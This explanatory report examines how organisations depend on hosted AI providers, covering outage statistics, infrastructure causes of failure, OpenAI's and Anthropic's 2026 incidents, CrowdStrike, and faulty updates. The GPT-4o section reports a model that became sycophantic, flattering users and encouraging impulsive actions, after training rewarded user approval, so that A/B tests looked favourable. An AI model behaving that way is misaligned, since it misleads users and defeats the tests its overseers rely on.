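# Dependence on a single AI provider: outages, faulty updates and compromise of hosted models

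## How does a hosted AI model reach the services that depend on it?

A hosted AI model runs on the computers of a provider, the company that sells access to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are providers, and so are cloud companies such as Microsoft that run models trained by other firms. Customers send text, sound or images to the provider over a network and get a reply, usually within seconds, without receiving a copy of the model.

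A hosted model can change, slow down or disappear because of an event at the provider, and the same event can affect every organisation that uses the model on the same day. By contrast, a program installed on a hospital's own machines generally stays the same until someone at the hospital changes it or a machine breaks. How far the effects of an event at the provider spread depends on the components between the model and the people who use its answers.

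### One request, from the consulting room to the data centre and back

A hospital may use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In a January announcement of its healthcare products, OpenAI (2026) named Abridge and Ambience among the companies that build such tools on its API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a hosted model and receives answers. The hospital buys from the application maker, may have no contract with the model's provider, and does not normally choose the model. Abridge has reported results from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, including a 25% relative gain on one measure in its own evaluation of clinical quality. A vendor that tests new models in this way presumably also decides when a new one starts writing the notes.

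The application turns the consultation into a transcript and attaches a system prompt, which contains standing instructions on what sort of note to write and in what format. Some application makers then send the request through a gateway, software that routes a customer's requests among several providers. OpenRouter, a large gateway, offers developers hundreds of models. AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) account for 130.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a week on OpenRouter, according to *2026* (2026), a market report by the American venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures. A gateway gives the application maker a choice of providers but adds another component that can fail.

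The provider first runs a login check on the request. This check can fail even when everything behind it is working. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a Microsoft monitoring alert in which six of the failures came from an application whose secret keys had expired.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, by three Microsoft engineers (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), describes the next steps on one large platform. A load balancer checks which machines are healthy and have free capacity, and groups requests into batches. An inference engine loads the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and computes the answer on a cluster of GPUs, the specialised chips that run large models. A separate layer, the control plane, holds the settings for all of this, from traffic routing to each model's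 configuration, so an engineer can change how the service behaves without touching the weights.

The provider may also choose which data centre handles a request. In Microsoft's global deployments, its systems send each request to whichever data centre is available, but customers can instead confine requests to a smaller zone or a single geography. Global deployments have the highest initial traffic limits and receive new models and features first, so customers who choose them for capacity also get changes early.

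Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classification models that look for harmful content in the prompt going into the model and in the answer coming out. A stricter filter might block a consultation about self-harm or an assault, even though such text is appropriate in a clinic. If the answer passes, it returns through the API to the application, which adds it to the hospital's records for the doctor to read and sign.

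Providers arrange these parts differently, but control over them usually falls out roughly as follows.

| Step | Who controls it | What can change without the hospital acting |
|---|---|---|
| Note-taking application | Application maker | Choice of model, layout of the note |
| Gateway, if there is one | Application maker or a gateway company | Which provider receives the request |
| API and login | Provider; the application maker keeps its own keys valid | Accepted request formats, usage limits, standing of the account |
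| Routing | Provider, within the region the application maker has chosen | Data centre and machine |
| Filters | Provider, with some settings open to the application maker | What the filters block |
| System prompt | Application maker; the provider may add text in some products | Standing instructions to the model |
| Weights and inference software | Provider | Model version, default settings, engine software |
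| Data centre | Provider or a cloud company | Hardware, power, network |

The hospital decides whether to use the software at all, and its doctors can correct a draft. Other companies, usually more than one, control everything in between. According to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), a party in an AI supply chain can generally see and control only the components it manages, not those upstream or downstream. If the notes get worse, the hospital cannot tell whether the application maker rewrote a prompt or the provider changed a setting.

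Knowing the cause of a fault would not always help a downstream organisation fix it. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) models the supply chain as a graph in which each component draws on others above it. It calls control over a component "m-dispersed" when the owner cannot, by changing that component alone, reverse changes made to anything up to m links above it. The note-taking application is one link below the hosted model, and the hospital's record system is two links below. If a new model version stops separating current medicines from past ones, the application maker may be able to fix this with a better prompt, in which case control is not dispersed in the formal sense. If no prompt restores the old behaviour, the application maker can only change supplier, and the hospital is even less able to fix the problem.

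### Four ways in which the dependence can fail

A single point of failure is a component whose failure stops every system that depends on it, because there is no working substitute. In a common-cause failure, several components thought to be independent fail from one shared cause. Hosted models can produce both. A hospital that used Abridge and kept Ambience in reserve would have two vendors and two applications, but both build on OpenAI's API. One fault there might stop both, unless at least one could generate its notes with another model. The shared component can also be smaller than a whole provider. About 96% of the 156 serious incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied affected a single endpoint, meaning one address at which the platform serves a model.

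In the most familiar kind of failure, the model doesn't answer. The request returns an error or times out. Staff see at once that the software is down and type the notes themselves until it recovers.

The service can also keep running but give a worse answer, for example by omitting an allergy or writing in a format that the record system misreads. Chen and colleagues examined incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. They classed 49.8% of the serious ones as degraded performance, 35.7% as failed deployments and 14.5% as "invalid inference", the category closest to a worse answer. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of all the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Part of the gap arose because the AI services were newer, with 45.9% still in development or preview. But the monitors were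 also mostly adapted from tools for other kinds of cloud service, and users were often the ones who noticed invalid inference. The 14.5% figure is therefore more likely too low than too high, because the database does not include bad answers that nobody reports.

A hostile answer comes from an attacker who has gained control of part of the path and uses it against the customer, for example to alter notes or copy transcripts. The answer may look worse than usual or perfectly good, and the attacker has good reason to keep it from looking like an attack.

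Finally, the provider can withdraw access by retiring the model, closing the customer's account or obeying a government order. The system still works, perhaps for other customers, so waiting for a repair won't restore access.

### The availability of a chain

Availability is the share of time in which a service works. AWS's *Availability*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, counts a system as working only if it performs its agreed function successfully when required. An availability of 99% allows 3 days and 15 hours of interruption a year, 99.9% allows 8 hours and 45 minutes, and 99.99% allows 52 minutes. The same guidance places cash-machine transactions at 99.999%, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year.

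AWS also separates hard dependencies, whose interruption directly interrupts the service, from soft ones, for which the application can compensate. A chain of three hard dependencies works only when all three work at the same moment. If they fail independently of one another, the probability of that is the product of their availabilities:

A = A1 × A2 × A3

Take a provider with an availability of 99.5%, and a gateway and an application with 99.9% each. These are illustrative figures. Then

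A = 0.995 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.993

or about 99.3%. A year has 8,760 hours, so the note-taking service is down for about 61 of them. For small failure rates the downtimes nearly add up: the provider contributes 43.8 hours and the other two components 8.8 hours each. A flawless gateway would save the hospital less than nine hours a year, whereas raising the provider to 99.9% would save about 35.

The assumption that the three components fail independently matters less here than one might expect. If their outages never overlap, the total downtime is 61.3 hours. If they tend to fail together, the total is lower, though never below the provider's own 43.8 hours. Shared causes of failure matter more for backups, because a backup helps only if it is working when the main service is down.

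The result is rough because the figures used to calculate it are usually promises or targets. AWS's *Availability with dependencies* notes that services often do better than they promise, so a system with two or three dependencies that each have a 99.99% agreement can still reach 99.99% itself. AWS therefore treats the calculation as useful for estimating an order of magnitude and little else. It concludes more firmly that having fewer dependencies makes failure less likely.

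The formula also does not capture much of what can go wrong. Many services measure availability by dividing successful responses by valid requests, and a fluent note with the wrong dose in it would normally count as a successful response. A dashboard would then show the service as up, although it was unavailable at that moment by AWS's strict definition.

### Why so many customers share so few providers

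Cost is the most obvious reason to rent a model. Large models need a great deal of specialised hardware, and Chen and colleagues name the difficulty of acquiring and managing it as the motive for cloud services that spare customers the investment. Convenience is another reason. Menlo Ventures (2025) found that companies were split between building and buying AI tools in 2024, but by the end of 2025 they were using more ready-made tools than ones they had built. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that an application built around one model's peculiarities can be expensive to "transplant" to another, and this reinforces the concentration.

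Quality, more than price, seems to explain why the renting is so concentrated, a pattern Menlo Ventures sums up as "money follows capability". The average price of models with freely downloadable weights fell to about $0.13 per million tokens in the year to September 2026, against $0.70 for closed models, according to *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese press report on Menlo's latest survey. Yet the cheaper models handled only 19% of the tokens that American enterprises used.

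The same survey has the best market-share figures for 2026. Anthropic receives 55% of enterprise spending on language model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Their combined share is 95%, up from 88% a year earlier. The figures are based partly on a September poll by Morning Consult of nearly 400 American enterprise decision-makers. Menlo has an interest in the results because it is an investor in Anthropic, which it ranks first.

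Other counts rank the companies differently. a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, an earlier survey by another venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, put OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on models at about 56% and found that 44% of enterprises used Anthropic in production. Part of the difference may reflect real change in the market, since Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated that OpenAI's share of enterprise usage fell from half at the end of 2023 to a quarter by mid-2025. The order of the leaders is uncertain and unstable, but both firms' surveys show the same three companies holding most of the market.

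Payment records avoid the problems of a questionnaire. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and bill payment, counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product in a given month, and its sample covers more than 85,000 American businesses (Benaich 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reported in November that 44.8% of them had paid Anthropic during October 2026, 40.6% had paid OpenAI and 6.3% had paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business. These are adoption rates, not market shares, because one business can pay several companies. Only 56.8% of the sample paid for any AI, so at least 28.6%, or half of all adopters, paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Paying both does not in itself give a business a backup, because it may well use one firm's coding tool and the other's chatbot, with neither able to take over the other's work.

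Shares of spending are an imperfect guide to dependence. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. These are mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services firms, so Menlo's percentages may describe software companies better than hospitals. Spending shares also understate the use of cheap models. At the prices above, open models' 19% of tokens would account for only about 4% of spending, which is the share Menlo reports. That 19% does not measure independence from providers either, since a customer can rent an open model from a hosting company just as it would a closed one.

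## How often do hosted models go down, and why?

Hosted models from the large providers fail often, though usually for an hour or two and seldom for every customer. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have reported API availability of between 99.17% and 99.99%, which over 90 days means between about 18 hours and 13 minutes of interruption. Most of the outages with a published cause began when an engineer or an automatic system changed part of the infrastructure around the models, such as a routing rule or a login service. Many models share this infrastructure, so one fault in it can stop them all.

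### The record up to August 2024

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers every outage and incident that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had posted by 31 August 2024 on their status pages, the public web pages where providers announce faults as they happen. It includes eight services: OpenAI's API, ChatGPT, DALL·E (an image generator) and Playground (a web page for trying out models); Anthropic's API, Claude chatbot and Console (which resembles the Playground); and Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters.

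Providers distinguish major outages, which most of a service's users experience, from partial ones, which reach a smaller share. Chu and colleagues followed an industry convention and counted each minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute. For each day,

scaled outage minutes = major minutes + 0.3 × partial minutes

availability = 1 − scaled outage minutes / 1,440

where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. The discount makes a large difference. Anthropic's API had 25 outages in just under 14 months, all of them partial, with a combined length of 1,675 minutes. Scaling reduces this to 502 minutes and gives an availability of 99.92%. Without scaling it would be about 99.72%, and a customer unlucky enough to fall in the affected group every time would have experienced that lower figure.

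Mean availability ranged from 99.59% for Character.AI to 99.94% for the Playground. The two APIs and the two main chatbots, which matter most to other businesses, fell in between.

| Service | Mean availability | Days without an outage | Median time to resolve an incident | Median time between incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | 99.82% | 92.7% | 74 minutes | 2.0 days |
| ChatGPT | 99.66% | 88.9% | 79 minutes | 2.0 days |
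| Anthropic API | 99.92% | 94.0% | 46 minutes | 2.1 days |
| Claude | 99.84% | 93.1% | 56 minutes | 1.7 days |

There was an incident every two days, but many were too minor to count as outages. Anthropic listed 80 incidents that involved its API but only 25 outages.

Mean repair times were two to four hours, well above the medians, because a few incidents lasted much longer than the rest. Between 6% and 8% lasted more than a day. These times run from when the provider first posts a notice to when it declares the incident closed, which doesn't match when users lose and regain service. On 10 April 2024, for example, users began reporting trouble with ChatGPT at about 17:30, but OpenAI didn't open an incident until 17:56. It found the cause at 20:39, released a fix ten minutes later and closed the incident at 20:56. Finding the cause took nine tenths of the three hours. More often, the longest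 stage was the last one, when engineers check that a fix has held and many users can presumably work again.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's failures clustered on weekdays, and all the services failed most often between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. Availability percentages count every minute equally, so an American clinic that used these services only in office hours probably lost more of its working time than the percentages imply. Heavier traffic or engineers making changes during their workday could explain the clustering, but the data can't separate the two explanations.

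Services from the same provider tended to fail together. When ChatGPT had an outage, OpenAI's API had one on the same day 49% of the time, compared with about 7% of all days in the API's record. At Anthropic the figure was over 80% for every pair of services. Chu and colleagues took the difference as a sign that Anthropic isolated its services poorly. Part of it may reflect the fact that Anthropic's three services all gave access to Claude, while DALL·E ran a different model from ChatGPT. But the gap remains when only the chatbots and APIs are compared. When the chatbot had an outage, Anthropic's API failed on the same day 83% of the time and OpenAI's 49%. Two failures on one day may have different causes, so the incident reports are better evidence. In those reports, 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services, whereas 58% of OpenAI's affected only one. Chu and colleagues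 found no tendency for different companies' services to fail together, although ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within hours of one another on 3 September 2026.

The study's main weakness is that it relies on the providers' own incident reports. Chu and colleagues argue that large failures attract too much attention to hide, which is plausible when a chatbot goes down but less so when an API is slow for a few customers. The reports also contain little information about causes. Only 6.15% included a post-mortem, a later account of what went wrong, and Anthropic published none for its API or Console. The study does not cover Google, the third of today's leading providers.

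### Availability in 2026

More recent figures come from the companies' status pages. OpenAI (2026) published averages for December 2025 to March 2026. Anthropic published 90-day figures on 10 June (Anthropic, 2026) and new ones on 26 August (Anthropic, 2026). Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* recorded both companies' numbers in early September.

| Service | Earlier figure | Later figure | Time lost in 90 days at the later figure |
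|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI APIs | 99.99% (December to March) | 99.94% (early September) | 1.3 hours |
| ChatGPT | 99.91% (December to March) | 99.64% (early September) | 7.8 hours |
| Claude API | 99.17% (10 June) | 99.46% (26 August) | 11.7 hours |
| claude.ai, the chatbot | 98.82% (10 June) | 99.36% (26 August) | 13.8 hours |

By early September, Anthropic's reported availability for its API had reached 99.5%, the same value assumed for a provider in the worked example of a three-part chain. Anthropic's API had higher availability than OpenAI's in 2024 but now has lower. Compared with Chu and colleagues' data, Anthropic's API is now down for roughly six times as long, and OpenAI's for about a third as long. Both companies' figures also vary considerably within a year, so last quarter's availability is a poor forecast of the next quarter's.

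The uptime figures are also less exact than their two decimal places suggest. OpenAI averages over all subscription tiers, models and types of error, and warns that individual customers' uptime may differ. Its 99.94% allows 78 minutes of lost service in 90 days, but that period included 23 July, when some API users had errors for nearly seven hours. Both can be true if most requests went through that day, or if the average spreads a fault in one API function over a dozen others. Either way, the average understates the disruption for customers in the affected region. Anthropic's 11.7 hours may also be an underestimate. If the company discounts partial outages as Chu and colleagues did, the same uptime percentage could represent as much as 39 hours of partial outage.

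Anthropic's separate service for government customers did much better, with 90-day uptime of 99.92% as of 10 June and 100% as of 26 August. It lost less than two hours in the first 90-day window, compared with 18 for the public API. The government service no doubt has less traffic, and the status page doesn't show how much equipment the two services share. Still, the gap suggests that much of the public API's downtime came from how Anthropic delivers Claude, including the load on the service, rather than from the model itself.

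The time a provider has an incident open overstates its downtime, because providers leave minor incidents open for days and list faults that stop nobody from using a model. One OpenAI incident in November lasted more than two days and concerned late data on costs. Pingoru, a company that tracks status pages, reports in *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) that OpenAI's API had at least one open incident during 54% of the hours in June. Its *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) gives 51% for Anthropic's chatbot in the same month. Neither service was down for half of June.

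Monthly incident counts show no common trend. Incidents at claude.ai fell from 44 in July to 9 in September, while those across OpenAI's products rose from 22 in August to 43 in October, according to Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026). OpenAI's total covers advertising accounts and the help desk as well as models, so it may have risen as OpenAI added products.

Customers can also find it hard to tell whether a provider is down. Notebookcheck found that status pages regularly lag behind users' own reports. On 14 August, customers had trouble reaching Anthropic's status page for about three hours because of an invalid security certificate.

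### What breaks inside a provider

Providers seldom explain failures on their status pages, so the best statistics on causes come from a provider's internal data. The two Microsoft studies behind the figures on symptoms and endpoints also sorted serious incidents by cause. Chen and colleagues used only high-severity incidents for which engineers had written a detailed explanation. Ranganathan and colleagues used 156 incidents from April to June 2025, more than a year after the data in Chen's study end.

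| Cause in Chen and colleagues | Share | Cause in Ranganathan and colleagues | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Inference engine | 60% |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Infrastructure | 20% |
| Code bugs | 21.5% | Model configuration | 16% |
| Incorrect use by customers | 14.1% | Operations | 4% |
| Operating errors by staff | 12.7% | | |

The studies seem to disagree about what usually goes wrong largely because they label incidents differently. Ranganathan and colleagues put an incident under "inference engine" when the software that computes answers failed. Timeouts made up 40% of that category and exhausted resources 29%. Those terms describe how the engine failed, not what overloaded it. If the overload happened because an engineer had set up too few copies of a model, Chen and colleagues would probably have blamed configuration, since they give that mistake as an example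 of a configuration problem.

Configuration faults also appear in more than one of Ranganathan and colleagues' categories. Wrong or missing headers, the labels sent with a request, account for 81% of "model configuration" incidents, and misconfigured deployment templates account for 26% of "infrastructure" incidents. Together they make up about 18% of all 156 incidents, not far from the 24.5% in the older study.

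Some of the engine failures were timeouts on long requests. The customer-facing part of the system sometimes returned a timeout even though the machines behind it went on to finish the answer. Engineers kept these connections open by, for example, sending the answer piece by piece. For one customer, the share of requests ending in a timeout fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. Ranganathan and colleagues chose that customer as an illustration, but they report similar gains for others.

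Engineers often restore service without removing the cause. Bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents Chen and colleagues studied, but only 7.6% of all the incidents ended with a correction to the code. Engineers ended 15.2% by rolling back to an earlier version or setting, and 22.4% with an improvised fix, such as slowing down one customer whose requests were overloading the service. Another 19.7% cleared up on their own. On average, incidents in generative AI services took about 70% longer to mitigate than those in Microsoft's other cloud services. Microsoft withheld the actual times.

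In Ranganathan and colleagues' data, a quarter of the serious incidents in April 2025 took more than about 32 hours to mitigate, and a quarter of those in May took more than about 49. OpenAI resolved roughly three quarters of the incidents in Chu and colleagues' data within three hours. One likely reason for the difference is that providers announce the failures that many customers notice and hurry to fix them, whereas a fault on a single endpoint can wait. A customer of a less popular model may therefore face a longer repair than the public record suggests.

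Neither study provides much evidence about the rare failures that take down a whole provider. Microsoft ranks incidents from severity 0, the worst, to 4. Ranganathan and colleagues' data contain only severity 2 and an internal grade of 2.5, so they presumably exclude outages of the entire platform. The providers' own write-ups are the main evidence on failures of that size, and OpenAI has published several in 2026.

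### OpenAI's outages of 2026

Several OpenAI services began to fail at about 9:46 p.m. Pacific time on 2 June. OpenAI (2026) traced the failures to a new configuration that made an internal service repeatedly open connections to a component that other services also needed. The connections used up shared capacity, and each group of customers then saw a different fault.

Software that used the Responses API, one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers, waited longer for answers because of a delay before the model started work. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies on a separate component to check whether a customer is sending too many requests. When that component malfunctioned, Codex rejected legitimate requests with error 429, the standard code for exceeding a limit. Some ChatGPT users couldn't log in. Engineers disabled the configuration and steered traffic away from the damaged part of the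 system. Codex recovered after about 50 minutes and the other services after two and a quarter hours. A developer who saw only the 429 errors could easily have spent that time looking for a fault in their own program.

The outage of 23 July began outside OpenAI and lasted much longer. OpenAI (2026) attributes it to routine network maintenance by an infrastructure provider. The provider's maintenance system mistakenly extended the work to additional devices, including ones that carried traffic into and out of its regions, and removed the routes that directed traffic. From 7:44 a.m. Pacific time, requests between OpenAI's services and the components they depended on failed or timed out. OpenAI's engineers started moving traffic out of the affected region about an hour later, and the provider had reversed the change by about 11:26.

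The outage would have ended there, but the provider's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a system with traffic, switched on in more regions and dropped OpenAI's traffic. OpenAI doesn't explain what triggered it, though a surge of rerouted or repeated requests might well resemble an attack. Engineers at both companies had to lift the protection and raise network limits before everything recovered at 2:26 p.m. Pacific time. On the American East Coast, the disruption lasted from 10:44 a.m. to 5:26 p.m. on a Thursday, most of a working day.

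OpenAI does not name the infrastructure provider. Notebookcheck mentions that Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, published an incident report dated 23 July about its West US region. That makes Azure a plausible but unconfirmed candidate.

Two days later, a faulty configuration update caused two login outages at OpenAI. According to OpenAI (2026), the update changed how requests reached an internal service, and the running version of that service could not handle the change. The service could no longer fetch essential user data, so logins and everything that depended on them failed in ChatGPT, the API and Codex. Engineers ended the disruption after 51 minutes by rolling back the update. They also tried to block the faulty configuration from returning, but a bug in the deployment system kept the block from working. About an hour and a half later, an automated deployment reapplied the configuration,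 and the same services failed for another 34 minutes.

The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reported that the outage was the company's fourth disruption in four days. The status page listed 12 affected components in the API and 15 in ChatGPT.

Two shorter outages had related causes. On 14 July, according to OpenAI (2026), a routing change sent too much of ChatGPT's web traffic to a small part of the available capacity and overloaded it for 40 minutes. Service recovered within about a minute of OpenAI reversing the change. On 4 March, several models lost capacity for half an hour. According to OpenAI (2026), a circuit breaker, which halts a process when something looks wrong, had paused the system that assigns machines to models. Other software kept queueing adjustments based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker released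 the queue, all the adjustments ran at once and took many inference engines out of service.

### Why one fault reaches every model

OpenAI described four other outages between November 2024 and early 2026, and each also followed a change to a running system. OpenAI's *Elevated Error Rate for ChatGPT and API* (2024) traced the failure of a large part of the company's traffic to one global change in Kubernetes, the software that manages its groups of machines. OpenAI (2025) reported that on 18 November 2025 an outside networking company released a faulty configuration that blocked OpenAI's websites for about three hours. The API and the mobile apps kept working. Early in 2026 a faulty setting caused widespread login failures, and OpenAI lost conversations in ChatGPT when an upgrade deleted routing resources that the service still needed.

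None of the nine write-ups lists a model's weights as the cause. The weights are a fixed file, and a provider keeps copies of it on many machines, so a broken machine takes out only a little capacity. Problems with login, routing or configuration can affect much more of the service, because a request for any model has to pass the same login check and a bad setting can reach thousands of machines within minutes.

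Anthropic explains its outages less fully, but they affect several products at once, which also suggests a fault in shared components. On 28 April, users could not reach claude.ai for more than an hour, and the API returned authentication errors, meaning it could not confirm who was calling. Anthropic's *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026) lists even the otherwise reliable government service among the affected products. Anthropic's status page for August shows three separate login failures within nine days.

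On 13 November, Anthropic (2026) reported a login problem that it closed after two hours. About an hour later its chatbot, API and coding tool began to fail, and recovery took two and a half hours. On 23 November errors affected all five current Claude models, from the small Haiku 5.5 to the flagship Fable 5.2, according to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Switching an application from one Claude model to another that morning would not have helped. Anthropic found the cause within minutes but did not name it in its updates. Five differently trained models are very unlikely to fail at once by coincidence, so the fault almost certainly lay in something they share.

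OpenAI's November incidents are similar. Pingoru lists a 42-minute failure on 9 November that affected login and 13 other parts of the API, and a six-minute failure of logins and sign-ups two days later. Payment can also be a shared point of failure. From 6 to 10 November, OpenAI had trouble charging some American business credit cards, and it warned API customers that their requests might fail if their prepaid balance ran out.

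The write-ups probably make such causes look more typical than they are, since a provider is more likely to explain a failure that everyone noticed. In Ranganathan and colleagues' data, nearly all serious incidents stayed within one endpoint, and most began in the inference engine. The write-ups and the data are consistent if everyday failures are mostly local and the rare wide ones start in the shared layers. Local failures may account for more lost hours at a single hospital, but wide ones stop many hospitals at the same time.

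Safeguards made several wide outages worse. The protection against attacks prolonged the 23 July outage, and the limit on excessive requests blocked legitimate customers on 2 June. Customers' own software can also worsen an outage. During the login failures early in 2026, programs that couldn't log in kept trying, and the extra traffic slowed recovery in one region by delaying delivery of the corrected settings. Programs that waited longer after each failed attempt would have added less traffic.

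OpenAI's promised fixes have had a mixed record so far. After 2 June the company said it was strengthening its checks on configuration changes and its use of staged rollouts, in which a change reaches a few users or machines first. After 14 July it promised better controls on routing changes, but eleven days later an incompatible routing change reached production.

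## What happens when a faulty update changes a model's behaviour everywhere?

A faulty update to a hosted model can reach every user within a day or two. If it stops the service, as the configuration changes behind OpenAI's outages did, everyone notices and engineers can usually undo it within hours. A regression, a change that makes a working system worse without necessarily stopping it, is harder to catch because the model still gives mostly reasonable-looking answers. In the documented cases since 2025, AI companies took between 16 hours and 34 days to reverse a regression or switch off the affected product.

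### A crash on eight million computers

The best-known faulty update of recent years was to security software, not a language model. CrowdStrike sells a program that organisations install on their own computers to detect attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it released new detection rules that made Windows crash, and it withdrew them at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). In those 78 minutes the rules reached more than eight million devices that then crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The usual estimate is 8.5 million.

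The detection rules spread so fast because CrowdStrike sent them straight from the cloud to every connected sensor, so that customers would be protected quickly against new kinds of attack. It released new versions of the sensor program gradually, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Customers who had stayed a version behind still received the same rules on the same morning. The rules crashed any Windows sensor running version 7.11, released in February, or later.

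CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of rule, introduced in version 7.11 of the sensor, that had 21 fields when the code applying the rules supplied only 20 values. This did no harm for nearly five months because every rule of that type had a wildcard in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to look for a value there. One of the July rules specified something to match in that field, and the sensor looked for a 21st value, read past the end of the list in memory and crashed. Windows crashed too, because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

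CrowdStrike's tests had missed the mismatch because they used the same wildcard. The program that checked new rules before release was written as if the sensor would supply 21 values, so it passed the faulty rule. CrowdStrike relied on that check, a stress test from March and the success of four earlier rules of the same type.

Withdrawing the rules protected computers that had not yet connected, but it did not repair the ones that had crashed. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later. A hosted model is easier to repair once the provider notices that something is wrong, because the provider can restore the old version for every customer on its own machines, without customers having to do anything.

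### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to the version of GPT-4o that ran in ChatGPT, and by the next day all users had it. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million. OpenAI later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, compared that account to a good outage postmortem, but for a "personality bug".

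The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals rates them on qualities such as correctness, safety and appeal to users, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The relative weights of the signals shape how the finished model behaves. The April update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

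Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, so the new signal from user feedback probably also made the model more sycophantic.

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it, and the automated tests generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of people on the old one. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its launch process did not include a test for it. It released the update because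 of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. Such tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, so they relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had taught the model to seek. A model that has learned to please people will tend to score well on these measures, and adding more people only makes the misleading result look more certain.

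OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days from the first release to the end of the rollback. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so users who found ChatGPT strangely enthusiastic had little reason to suspect a new version.

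The company has since promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an extra test phase for volunteers.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got worse in March and April 2026 although nobody had retrained the models behind it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

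| Change | In effect | What users noticed | Why it got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Less capable answers | Anthropic knew of a small loss in tests and judged the extra speed worth it |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour |
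| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | Worse code | The first set of tests showed no loss |

The faults affected Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit that other developers use to build agents. They did not affect the API, so companies that sent their own requests to Claude through it avoided them, but a company that had built a product on the SDK could have inherited a fault.

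The first change lowered the default effort setting from high to medium, deliberately trading some capability for speed. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable in Anthropic's tests. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and it eventually restored high effort. The tests seem to have measured the loss correctly, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it.

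The second change was meant to save money and time. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can check why it made a particular edit. When a user returned after more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The deletions also stopped the system from reusing stored copies of earlier text, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits faster than expected.

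This bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and a period of use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most sessions, and finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, along with the other code needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Automated review may therefore catch more such faults in future if the reviewing model can see all the relevant code.

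The third change was a prompt instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks and found no regression. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

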